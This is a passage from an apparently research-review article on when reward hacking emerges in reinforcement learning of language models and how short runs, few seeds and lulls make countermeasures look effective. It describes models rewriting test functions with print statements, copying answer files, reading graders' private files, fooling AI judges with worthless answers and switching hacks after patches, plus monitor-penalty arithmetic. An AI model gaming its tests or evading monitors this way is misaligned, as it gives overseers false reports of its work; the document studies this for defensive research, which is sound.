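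A systematic learner that can see whether an action moved it forward can try each of the 20 actions at each of the four positions, which takes at most 80 attempts. Its wait grows in proportion to the length of the chain, rather than exponentially as the random learner's does. Partial credit has a similar effect. If the score rises a little with each correct action, a random learner can find the actions one at a time, at about 20 attempts each, or 80 in total, not counting the time it needs to learn each one. Some long tasks give partial credit, such as the office tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, where a score below 0.70 counts as it stands and anything higher counts as 1. A hack that raises such a score step by step is easier to find than one that is rewarded only when complete.

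Exploration methods try to make a random learner search more systematically, often by rewarding novelty. Count-based exploration, for example, records how often the agent has reached each situation and rewards rare ones. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested this in a simulated world with movable boxes. When the counts covered only the positions of the boxes, the agent explored widely and kept moving them. When the counts used fuller descriptions that included rotation and speed, the agent moved the boxes much less. The researchers concluded that in a complex environment, people have to choose by hand which dimensions to explore. People looking for an unknown loophole don't know which dimensions to choose.

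Plain GRPO has no novelty bonus, so it relies on the randomness of the model's word choices to find new behavior. Entropy, a measure of that randomness, fell during training in the stable runs of Zhang and colleagues but grew in *Agent Lightning v1.0*. The chance of finding a rare hack can therefore rise or fall during training, and a nearly deterministic policy may stop finding anything new.

The theory still predicts absolute discovery times poorly for language models, because they don't start from random behaviour. A model pretrained on a lot of text about software has already learned that a repository's history contains later fixes, so looking there may be a fairly likely action from the start of training. Pretraining gives no such advantage for a loophole peculiar to one test harness. Two hacks that take the same number of actions can therefore have very different discovery times, and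 counting actions won't reveal which will be found sooner.

A model could also fail to discover a hack because it deliberately avoids exploring. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility for high-reward behaviour in general.

### Hide-and-seek, 2019

The best-known examples of exploits that appear late in long episodes come from game-playing agents. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Each episode lasted 240 time steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team earned any reward. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes and ramps in the simulator.

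| Behaviour | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes | about 25 million |
| Seekers climb in over ramps | about 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes ("box surfing") | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box first | about 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing at almost 390 million episodes. The earlier figures are also approximate, since Baker and colleagues elsewhere report that their default model took 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp locking.

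The researchers who ran the hide-and-seek experiment had expected the ramp defence to be the last new strategy. If they had stopped training there, they would not have seen box surfing, which took more than three times as many episodes to appear. Box surfing worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding on to the box beneath its feet. The seekers still had to find the hiders to earn their reward, so by a strict definition this was an exploit of the physics and not a reward hack.

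Box surfing also shows how the assumption of a constant $p$ can fail. The seeker has to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and then move it. The trick helps only against hiders who lock their ramps and leave their boxes unlocked. Hiders didn't do this early in training, so for the first 100 million episodes or so there was little reason for the trick to spread even if an agent had stumbled on it.

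The batch-size experiments partly match the waiting-time formula. Larger batches reached the ramp defence in fewer weight updates, while the number of episodes hardly changed, as expected if the wait depends on episodes rather than updates. This held for batches as small as 32,000 units of ten consecutive time steps. At 16,000 and 8,000, the runs "never converged", in the paper's words. According to OpenAI's own, more careful account, these runs never reached that stage in the allotted number of episodes, so they might have reached it with more.

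These findings don't transfer directly to language models. The hide-and-seek agents started with no knowledge of the world, learned against opponents who were also learning, and needed hundreds of millions of episodes, thousands of times as many as the coding runs described earlier. Baker and colleagues also didn't vary episode length, so although their agents found exploits late in training with long episodes, the study doesn't show that the length of the episodes caused the delay.

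### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's benchmark comes closer to present-day agents and does vary something like episode length, by changing how many tasks are chained together. He tested 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, giving each a command line, a Python interpreter, access to files and 15 minutes per task. The four task families (data pipelines, log analysis, program speed-ups and the reconstruction of damaged datasets) are each a sequence of six tasks. A model did the tasks separately or in chains of two to seven, where later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones.

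Automatic rules search the logs for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's private files, editing the benchmark script or forging intermediate results. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 94% of the flags. He found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. They rose sharply at five, where the mean rate was 8.1%, and levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. Thaman attributes the rise to hidden checks rather than length. In every family, the fifth task is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. The agent can verify its own work on the first four tasks, but from the fifth on it has to submit without knowing whether the answer is right. Going from four tasks to five therefore both lengthens the chain and introduces hidden checks,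 and the later plateau fits the hidden checks better than it fits length. Each model ran only five chains at each length, so a single exploit moves a model's rate by 20 percentage points.

A second comparison is more informative about long tasks. Thaman built harder versions with the same loopholes, which raised the median honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.2%, an increase too small to mean much by itself. The harder versions also have tighter time limits and more hidden checks, so length is again not the only difference. Still, the result fits the idea that shortcuts become more appealing as the honest solution gets longer. In one log-analysis task, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file with the answers and copied them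 in two.

The benchmark's most quoted result compares two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and text pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on supervised examples, exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning.

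The breakdown by family is less trustworthy. It gives V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8%, which the stated sample sizes can't produce, because with ten instances of six tasks per family, a single exploit would be 1.7%. The overall gap is large enough to remain even with considerable error, but this inconsistency makes it less convincing.

More fundamentally, Thaman measures how often finished models exploit loopholes, not when a hack first appears in training. R1-Zero's exploit rate of 13.9% could come from a hack it found at the tenth training step or the last, or from a general tendency to take shortcuts that it never needed to discover in any one environment. The benchmark does support the view that models with more reinforcement learning hack more, and that harder tasks bring out more hacking.

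### Dating a hack in agent training

The studies that plot the onset of reward hacking step by step (Wong and colleagues, *SimHack* and *From Rebound to Remedy*) all use puzzles that the model answers in a single response. The claim that long episodes can delay discovery rests on theory, experiments with older game-playing agents, and indirect evidence.

Accounts of multi-turn training tend to list the exploits and the fixes, but not when an exploit was first rewarded. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early run their agent recovered the target code from leftover build files, archives and package caches in 12.33% of all feature-development episodes and in 42.84% of those that earned any reward. Those shares cover the whole run, so they are equally consistent with an exploit that was present from the start and one that took over halfway. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports multi-turn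 training of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding environments with known loopholes. It compares hack rates on separate tests before and after training, which also cannot show when the hacking began.

Multi-turn training doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on whole conversations with a simulated user, scored by a model of human preferences. The curves resembled those from single-turn training. Quality on a separate test, MindEval, rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and some of the same hacks appeared, such as stacking several questions in one reply. But language models stack questions now and then even before this training, so these hacks had no discovery phase for longer episodes to stretch. The result therefore leaves open whether longer episodes delay the discovery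 of a hack that starts at a rate of one in 100,000.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn training to future work, but suggests that hacking may be more pronounced there because an agent can exploit the reward through a sequence of intermediate actions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives a reason to expect opportunities for this. It distinguishes leaks built into a coding environment, such as an uncleaned Git history, from shortcuts that arise from how an agent gathers information as it works. Cleaning the environment beforehand cannot remove all of these shortcuts.

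*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives the most direct sign that loopholes can go unused during agent training. The model's developers already knew that their agents passed tests by recovering published fixes, and they had procedures to clean the environments. Their efforts against hacking then uncovered many exploit paths that they had not observed during training and that the cleaning did not cover. Agents may have used some of these paths unnoticed and may not yet have found others.

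## How a short run makes a countermeasure look effective

If a model trained with a countermeasure shows no hacks, the countermeasure may have worked, but other explanations are possible, and more than one can apply to the same run. The model may not have found the hack yet, or the countermeasure may only have delayed it. The run may have stopped during a temporary drop in hacking, or the team may have been lucky with its random seeds. The model may also be about to start using a different hack that the team isn't measuring.

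### No run has found the hack

A run of 500 steps with 32 episodes per step has an 85% chance of missing the hack that turns up in one episode in 100,000. Suppose a team trains three models this way with a countermeasure that has no effect. The three runs contain 48,000 episodes in total, so the chance that none of them shows the hack is $e^{-0.48}$, or about 62%. With a perfect countermeasure, the chance would be 100%. Three clean runs are therefore only 1.6 times as likely with a perfect countermeasure as with a useless one, which makes them very weak evidence that a countermeasure works.

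Training three more models without the countermeasure helps only partly. All six runs stay clean about 38% of the time, and the team can then see that it has not tested the countermeasure. In another 24% of cases, the hack appears in at least one untreated run but in none of the treated runs, so a useless countermeasure looks effective.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran into this problem with flaws they already knew about. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on maths problems, with a second language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". In an audit, one judge accepted each of these on more than 60% of the problems. But when the model trained against that judge for 300 steps, only 5 of its 76,800 attempts were of the 14 known worthless kinds, and hacking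 never became common.

Three more runs, against another easily fooled judge, also showed no hacking. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples of the worthless answers, so that it gave them more often, and it hacked within the same 300 steps in all three matching runs. Any countermeasure tried on the original model would have appeared to work perfectly in those 300 steps, even if it had no effect.

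A model can also be too unskilled to hack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) followed up on MONA, a training method meant to stop agents from learning multi-step hacks. Its pilot runs in a small simulated game lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agents didn't hack, but the researchers warn that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". Most of the pilots also used a single seed.

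A monitor can flag many rollouts in a short run even if none of them contains a hack. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 256 rollouts per step, it would flag about 13 rollouts per step, or nearly 800 in 60 steps. A team could easily mistake these false alarms for evidence that the penalty is working. The relevant comparison is how many rollouts earned reward through the loophole in runs with and without the penalty.

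### The countermeasure only slows the hack

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues published results from an earlier version of their coding environment, with 200 training steps and three seeds for each condition. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps, so the model probably found the hack early, even if some attempts failed. Still, in the runs without a countermeasure, hacking did not take hold until about 80 to 100 steps into training.

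Any countermeasure would have looked effective in a run of 60 steps. By the end of training, though, the untreated models hacked about 79% of the time on test puzzles. Another 14% of the time, they solved the puzzle but also wrote their own `run_tests()`.

The researchers compared a penalty with screening, using several monitors for each. Their perfect monitor checked every answer against the real tests, which a team that didn't know about the loophole could not do. With this monitor, hacking stayed near zero under the penalty and was 0.9% under screening. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

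They then flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels at random to imitate a less accurate one. At 90% accuracy, the penalty failed to prevent hacking in one of three runs. Around step 50 of that run, the monitor missed a few hacks, which earned full reward. By about step 100, roughly 20% of rollouts were hacks.

With a penalty of 3.0 and 90% accuracy, a hack still earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer.

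False alarms make this worse because they penalize honest answers. The table below shows a simplified calculation that assumes the monitor is equally accurate on every kind of answer.

| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for a hack | For an honest wrong answer | For an honest correct answer | Hacking pays on puzzles that the model solves less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | never pays |
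| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 20% of the time |
| 70% | 1.4 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 60% of the time |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | always pays, unless the model solves every puzzle |

Wong and colleagues (2026) compare the hack's reward of 0.8 with an average of about 1.25 for an honest attempt, based on a solve rate of about 35% when hacking breaks out. The table gives the same average at that rate. An honest attempt therefore gets more reward on the average puzzle, but GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same puzzle. On a puzzle that the model almost never solves, the hack still gets 0.8 and an honest attempt about 0.2, so the penalty reduces the incentive to hack on these puzzles but doesn't remove it.

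A larger penalty can remove the incentive. If the monitor is right with probability $a$ and the penalty is $P$, a hack earns $3.5 - aP$ on average and an honest wrong answer earns $0.5 - (1-a)P$. Hacking stops paying on every puzzle once

$$P > \frac{3}{2a-1}$$

which is 3.75 at 90% accuracy and 7.5 at 70%. The researchers suggested a penalty of 4.0 for the 90% monitor, which is enough by this rule. But a larger penalty also hits innocent answers harder. In the later study, they tried a maximum penalty of 6.0, scaled by the monitor's score, and in 40% of those runs the model stopped solving almost any puzzles.

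A weak penalty could greatly delay onset. In the simplified growth model for rare hacks, with a penalty of 3.0 and a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, only the uncaught tenth reinforce hacking, so the slow early phase takes ten times as long. An onset at step 90 would move to about step 900. In the run with the 90% monitor, hacking took off far sooner, so the actual delay can be much smaller than the model predicts.

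Other changes to training can also postpone a hack without removing the loophole. *SimHack* used a simulator to choose puzzle orders expected to delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. If hacking normally began at step 90, it would instead begin around step 177. A team that changed the order and stopped at step 150 could wrongly report that it had prevented hacking.

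Wong and colleagues found a smaller effect when they gave partial reward for passing some of the tests. Hacking broke out slightly later, though the delay was not statistically significant, and it ended at about the same level. The time to the first hack did not change, but the time between the first hack and the breakout grew because the first 50 hacks got smaller advantages than usual. A team that logged only the first hack would miss this delay, and a team that stopped training just before the breakout would wrongly conclude that partial reward prevents hacking.

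The same study provides the best available test of whether hacking was only delayed. Wong and colleagues trained on puzzles that the model solved 49% of the time at the start, compared with 20% for their standard set. All ten untreated runs on the standard set hacked, but only 60% of those on the easier set did, about 70 steps later on average. The remaining runs might have hacked after step 400, when training ended, so the researchers continued all ten easy-set runs to step 800. Hacking rates and coding performance barely changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

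This is good evidence that the easier puzzles prevented some hacking, at least up to step 800. But it comes from about four runs, because the other six had already hacked by step 400. If each clean run had a 30% chance of starting to hack in the added steps, all four would stay clean 24% of the time.

The learning rate is a second reason for caution. It falls during a run, and the account of the extension does not include the schedule the researchers used after step 400. If the rate was almost zero during the added steps, they would have changed the model very little, and a late hack would have had little chance to spread.

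### The run stops during a lull

In some runs, hacking attempts fall before successful hacking takes over. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct could rewrite the test function that scored them, although no prompt suggested it. The researchers chose these models because they came out before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became routine, so any hacking should have come from the experiment rather than earlier training.

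Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds.

| Training steps | What the model mostly does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Rewrites the tests using real assertions | Its own solutions fail them, so few hacks earn reward |
| 10 to 25 | Tries to solve the puzzles | It solves few of them, because they are medium or hard |
| 25 onward | Rewrites the tests using print statements | The tests always pass, and hacking takes over |

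If a team adds a penalty at the start and stops training at step 25, it sees many attempts to rewrite the tests, then a steep decline, then mostly honest work. The penalty appears to have worked, but the same decline happens without one, because the early attempts earn no more reward than ordinary failures. By step 200, untreated Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test puzzles and untreated Llama on 78.9%. With the loophole closed for testing, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the puzzles, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without the loophole.

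The researchers suggest that honest practice during the lull teaches the model what kind of output passes, which then helps it hack. They infer this from the change of strategy, and none of their experiments isolates the effect. A simpler explanation is that a few answers used print statements from early on. Such a rare hack would spread slowly at first, hidden by the much larger number of failed attempts. Counting the print-statement answers separately from step 0 would help decide between the two explanations.

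The experiments that capped correct rollouts showed that the lull lasts longer when honest reward is plentiful, so a team's choices can lengthen it. For example, a pilot on easier tasks supplies more honest reward, so it is likely to stay free of hacks for longer than the real run would.

Phi-4-mini did not return to hacking on the easier problems, but the study's standard run is 200 steps, so hacking might have resumed in a longer run. The 800-step check by Wong and colleagues makes lasting prevention more plausible, although they used a different model.

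Hacking can take over at very different points in training, even in studies with similar settings. *From Rebound to Remedy* and the December 2025 experiments both used LeetCode puzzles, 256 rollouts per step, the same rewards and the same peak learning rate. Hacking took over from about step 25 in the first and at about steps 80 to 100 in the second. One likely reason is that the models in *From Rebound to Remedy* tried the hack in a large share of rollouts at the start, while those in the December 2025 experiments tried it in fewer than one in 1,000. A run long enough to show hacking in one model may be far too short for another.

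A treatment can also suppress hacking only temporarily. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers took a model that already hacked and trained it on the true reward. The model stopped using the exploit, but the researchers could still elicit signs of the same strategy about as strongly as before, and hacking rebounded quickly. If they had measured only the model's behaviour during this treatment, they would have concluded that the hack was gone.

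### A few random seeds give a lucky result

Once a hack is common enough, each update makes it more common, so a run rarely settles between little hacking and frequent hacking. In the December 2025 experiments, most treated runs either stayed clean or rose to hacking rates of 40% to 60%. Across all levels of monitor accuracy, four screening runs ended with hacking rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

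An average over such runs may not match any of them. The three runs with the 90% monitor averaged 15% hacking, but hacking took off in only one. If the other two had no hacking, that one was at about 45%. Someone reading only the average might picture three models that each hack occasionally, rather than two that don't hack and one that hacks nearly half the time.

Small samples can mislead even if the team reports every run. If a countermeasure fails in 40% of runs, three runs will all stay clean about 22% of the time. Something like this may have happened with perfect screening. In the December experiments, three seeds averaged 0.9% hacking after 200 steps. In the later study, Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds for 400 steps, and hacking broke out in four of them, even though the monitor removed every full hack from training.

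This comparison is confounded because the later study also used a newer version of the environment and ran twice as long. The extra steps may explain some of the breakouts, and chance variation between seeds may explain others. These two effects are hard to separate when both push the result in the same direction.

The number of seeds may also affect what researchers conclude about monitors. Wong and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a monitor's accuracy and the amount of hacking with three seeds, but with ten seeds, their more accurate simulated monitors allowed less hacking.

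The earlier experiments also seemed to show that a probe with about 80% accuracy during training worked better than a simulated monitor with 90%. The model hacked in none of the three runs with the probe and in one of the three with the simulated monitor. A difference of one run could easily be luck.

In the later study, penalties from a probe trained on other kinds of deception failed in most runs. A probe trained on hacks from the same environment did much better and suppressed hacking both on the seeds that supplied its training data and on new ones. The early probe was also trained on examples of the loophole it was meant to guard against, so its success may be real. But a team that doesn't know the loophole could not build such a probe.

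The time at which hacking starts also varies between runs of the same recipe. *SimHack* used ten runs of each of eight training recipes and repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five. The two groups' median onset times differed by 23.5% on average. A countermeasure that appears to delay hacking by a fifth may therefore have had no effect, even if the comparison used five runs with it and five without.

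A team can sometimes spot this problem in its existing results. If hacking rates vary widely among the untreated runs, or if some treated runs learn to hack while others don't, another seed could produce either outcome. The team should then report how many runs learned to hack and the hacking rate in each run, and add seeds before comparing countermeasures.

### One hack replaces another

The breakouts under perfect screening also show how the definition of a hack can let some hacking behavior through. Wong and colleagues screened out only full hacks, so an answer that solved the puzzle and also replaced `run_tests()` stayed in training and earned full reward. Each of these answers reinforced the habit of writing `run_tests()`.

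In one run the researchers examined, most of what remained after screening was either correct answers with a rewritten test function or failed attempts to hack. The model was learning to replace the tests on every puzzle, which produced a full hack on the puzzles it could not solve. Under a penalty, these hacks would have earned less reward than a correct answer in the same group, so the update would have weakened the habit.

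A broader definition of a hack, like the one in *SimHack*, would have shown the rise while the narrower hack rate was still near zero. *SimHack* uses a similar environment but also counts a correct answer as a hack if the answer's own tests are weaker than the real ones. Wong and colleagues later paired screening with a more sensitive monitor so that screening would also remove many of the attempts.

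A model can exploit a new loophole after one is closed. In four of their runs against a judge, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that blocked one kind of worthless answer. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the kind that had won in the original run. Hacking then began with a different kind of answer, only 10 and 20 steps later than before. The researchers measured hacking every 10 steps, so the delays were only one and two measurements long. If training had ended during that delay, the rule would have appeared to stop the hacking.

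A new hack can take over even when nobody blocks the old one. In another set of runs, the researchers taught the model two kinds of worthless answer. In three of four runs with the same design, the second kind began to increase rapidly 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted the second kind more often, but the model produced it less often at the start, so its rewards accumulated more slowly.

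Once the first hack made up most of each group, the average reward was high, and only an answer that the judge accepted more often could beat it. The hack that replaces the first one can therefore be more reliable, and a test that ends with the first hack stops before the later one appears.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found the same kind of switching in a model that already hacked. The researchers closed two of three groups of exploits without telling the model, and its hacking concentrated on the group that still earned reward. A team that counted only hacks from the two closed groups would have concluded that the countermeasure worked.

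*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated a society that patches its rules each time someone exploits them, and extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments. In most of them, the model reached its best score early. The number of loopholes it had discovered kept growing through all 100 rounds, and later outputs often reused the old exploit in a form that satisfied the wording of the patch. A flat reward curve is therefore a poor reason to stop looking for new hacks.

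Longer training can also weaken the monitor. In one run by Wong and colleagues in which the model never hacked, the share of known hacks that the monitor could recognize fell from 89% to 48%.

| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No run has found the hack | The untreated runs are clean too, and no rollout has earned reward through the loophole | Train untreated models until they hack, or plant a hack so that they find it early |
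| The countermeasure only slows the hack | Rewarded hacks are still increasing when the treated runs end, or those runs end soon after the untreated onset | Continue the treated runs well past the untreated onset, with a learning rate high enough for a hack to spread |
| The run stops during a lull | Attempts fall in treated and untreated runs alike, while honest scores stay low | Count attempts and rewarded hacks separately, and train past the point where untreated runs return to hacking |
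| A few random seeds give a lucky result | Some runs stay clean and others break out, and the average matches none of them | Add seeds, and report the outcome of every run |
| One hack replaces another | The known hack stays rare while related behaviour spreads, or reward rises without better results on the real task | Count a broad class of suspicious behaviour, check answers against the real standard, and keep watching after the known hack has gone |

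## Estimating when an untreated model would start to hack

Most of these remedies depend on knowing the training step at which the same model would start hacking without intervention, and a team doesn't know that step when it plans a study. The surest way to find it is to train the model several times without the countermeasure until it hacks. That can take as much compute as the experiment itself, so a few groups have tried to predict the step with less. The answer also depends on how a team defines "start".

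### What counts as the start

The earliest candidate for the start of hacking is discovery, the first rewarded hack. A team with a reliable check for the hack can log discovery easily, but it can come long before the takeoff. In Prime Intellect's "Tuesday" run, discovery probably came more than 90 steps before the takeoff. A team that set its run length by discovery would stop while the hack was still spreading slowly.

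*SimHack*, which tries to predict onset before training begins, uses a much later point. Its onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks,

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}$$

where $H_t$ is the share of hacks at step $t$. Random variation alone is unlikely to push a rare hack past one half, so this date is easy to defend. It still depends on what counts as a hack. SimHack's labels include failed attempts, in which the model writes a weak test function and its solution earns nothing. If the early failed attempts in *From Rebound to Remedy* made up more than half of the rollouts, SimHack's rule would put the onset at the very start of training, well before rewarded hacking took over.

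Lyu and colleagues used a low threshold with safeguards against noise. Every 10 steps, their model answered 100 evaluation problems twice. For each kind of worthless answer, they measured the share of the 200 answers that were wrong answers of that kind and that the judge accepted. Onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations in which this share is at least five percentage points, or ten answers, above its level at step 0. Measuring the rise from step 0 keeps the judge's ordinary mistakes from counting as hacking. When they varied the threshold between 2.5 and 10 points and sometimes accepted a single evaluation, the number of onsets in their 24 core runs ranged from 9 to 12. The rule can therefore affect whether a run counts as having hacked, as well as the estimated onset step.

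Some hacks grow gradually, with no sharp start. This happens in two of the environments of Wong and colleagues, the medical chat and one in which the model writes short biographies and can gain reward by inventing facts. For these two environments, they also report the hacking rate at the end of training.

A team can measure the share of rollouts that contain a hack only if it can label each one. Labeling is easy when the model rewrites a test function and much harder with open-ended text, where a higher score from an AI judge may come from a better answer or from a quirk of the judge.

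### Onset dates when researchers add the flaw themselves

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this problem by adding a known quirk to the judge. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who wrote the survey of reward hacking.) They built their environment, CHERRL, partly to test an AI agent that looks for the onset of hacking in training logs.

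In CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge looks for one particular feature and adds a bonus if it finds it. The model trains on the sum,

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The researchers can see the clean score throughout, so they know how much of any rise comes from the bonus.

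The researchers estimate when hacking starts from two signals: the reward gap, which is the average difference between the biased score and the clean one, and the share of the highest-scoring answers that show the feature. After smoothing over five steps, both signals have to pass their thresholds at the same step. Since any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they use 12 combinations, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They report the most common onset step and the range from earliest to latest.

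They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, each pairing one of two kinds of task with one of four rewarded features. The tasks came from VerInstruct, a set of instructions to follow, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The features were particular words (such as "feel free" at the end of a medical answer), a warm or polite tone, praise for the model's own answer, and a fixed layout.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
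|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | tone | none | | |
| HealthBench | layout | none | | |

The latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest, with the same model, training method and bonus. In a 400-step test of a countermeasure against the self-praise bonus, a team would have seen no takeover with or without the countermeasure.

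The ranges in the table show how much the estimated date changes when the thresholds change within one run, so they are not confidence intervals. Each setting appears to have had only one run. The gap between 68 and 478 is too large to be due to chance, but the order of 91 and 116 might well reverse in a repeat.

The choice of thresholds matters more when the feature spreads slowly. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the feature rose from 20% of answers at step 93 to 60% at step 111, so any sensible rule gives nearly the same starting step. In the VerInstruct layout run, the feature reached 20% at step 171 and 30% only at step 311. The researchers attribute this slower spread to the layout being harder for the model to produce. When they asked the untrained model for the required layout, it complied 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

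The layout runs also show that the measured onset can depend on its definition even when the behaviour doesn't change. Wang and colleagues repeated the setting with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The feature reached 30% of answers at step 311 or 312 whatever the bonus, but the combined rule put the onset at step 316 with the smallest bonus, 301 with the middle one and 262 with the largest. This is probably because the reward gap is roughly the bonus times the share of answers that receive it, so a gap of 0.08 requires 27% of answers to receive a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% to receive a bonus of 1.0. If the thresholds stayed the same, runs with a larger bonus would pass them sooner even though the model behaves no differently. Teams that compare onsets across reward scales should also report the share of rollouts that show the behaviour.

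### Features that go with failed answers

The researchers explain the differences in timing by the odds ratio in the last column of the table. This ratio compares the odds that a successful answer has the feature with the odds that a failed answer has it. For example, if 5% of successful answers and 9% of failed ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.53. The researchers measured it over the first 60 steps, before any run had hacked, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5.

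The two self-praise settings have the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. The proposed mechanism is plausible. Ordinary training makes successful answers more likely, along with any features that accompany them. The task reward makes features that accompany failed answers less likely, and the bonus has to overcome that before such a feature can spread.

The rank correlation between ratio and onset in the six runs is −0.83. With six points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction comes up by chance about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues write that lower ratios go with later onsets at every bonus size, but in the two settings they repeated with other bonus sizes, the lower ratio mostly went with the earlier onset. At a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench words had a lower ratio than the VerInstruct layout (0.79 against 0.88), but hacking began much earlier, at step 133 against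 316. The order is also reversed at a bonus of 1.0 and matches their claim only at 0.5.

The odds ratio also leaves out how common the feature is to begin with, which matters a great deal in the waiting-time calculations. The researchers suspect that rarity explains why the model never hacked in two settings. Polite closings are unusual in answers to VerInstruct's instructions, and rigid layouts are unusual in medical answers, so the model may have needed many more training steps to find and use these features. They did not extend the runs to check, so both runs are censored and show only that hacking starts after the last step, if at all.

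### A forecast from the starting model alone

Lyu and colleagues measured rarity directly and used it to forecast the date. Before training, they sampled the starting model to see how often it gave each kind of worthless answer, and they ran each kind past the judge to see how often it was accepted. The product of these two rates and the 256 responses in a training step is the expected number of rewarded hacks per step at the start, which they call exposure. For an exposure of $x$, their fit to the first onset in each of 12 runs gives

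$$t_{\text{onset}} \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

An exponent so close to 1 means that a hack with half the exposure takes about twice as long to appear. In the simplified growth model for rare hacks, the time to onset is similarly proportional to $1/p_0$.

The researchers then recorded forecasts for ten further runs before training them, each with a 90% window from about half to almost twice the predicted step. They predicted the right hack in nine of the ten runs, and all nine onsets fell inside their windows. In the six runs where they had taught the model only two kinds of worthless answer, the hack began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. These forecasts were late, which is the safer error for a team choosing a run length.

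Before the researchers taught the original model any worthless answers, it produced them in 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if the judge had accepted every one, the exposure would have been below 0.03. At that exposure, the formula puts onset at around step 10,000, though extrapolating this far is risky because the formula is based on runs with exposures of about 2 and above. The researchers' runs lasted 300 steps and took 5.5 to 7 hours each when no hack took over, so reaching step 10,000 would have taken more than a week on a single GPU.

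The method has two limitations. First, the constant 281 is specific to one training recipe. Prime Intellect's "midnight" had an exposure of about 2, for which the formula predicts an onset near step 140, but the word appeared in half of the stories at step 18, in a run with a learning rate 100 times as high. Second, exposure doesn't account for competition from honest answers. On easy problems, some worthless answers had exposures as high as 9.4, which predicts an onset near step 30, but none took off in 300 steps. The judge was already accepting more than 60% of the model's answers to those problems, so an accepted hack had little advantage over the rest of its group.

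### Simulating the training run

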